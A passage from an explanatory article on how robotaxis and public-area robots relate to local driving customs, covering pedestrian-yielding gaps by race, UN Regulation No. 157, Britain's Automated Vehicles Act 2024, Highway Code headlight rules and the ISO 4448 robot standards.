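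Robotaxi fleets could also narrow the racial gap in how often cars stop for pedestrians. Suppose the first car stops for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black ones, as in the later Portland experiment. If a fifth of those cars were robotaxis that always stopped, the rates would rise to about 67% and 59%, and the gap would fall from 10 percentage points to 8. Robotaxis that copied local drivers would leave it at 10. The benefit could be larger, because Goddard and colleagues suspect that drivers are more likely to pass a Black pedestrian after seeing the car ahead do so.

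### What the rules say about custom

Current rules for automated vehicles deal mainly with law and safety. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating, but not with customs outside the law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally, and defines driving legally as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Following a custom that breaks the law would count against the car, however many local drivers do the same.

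Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. Many British drivers still use a flash to give way, so a robotaxi should expect other drivers to pull out when someone flashes their headlights at them.

There is less guidance for pavements and corridors. ISO 4448 is a planned series of international standards for robots in public areas, including pavements. The first part, from 2024, is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. Even a full ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Laws that require delivery robots to yield are stricter, but they cover only who goes first between a robot and a pedestrian. If two people reach a doorway together and a robot is blocking it, these laws don't determine which person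 the robot should let through first.
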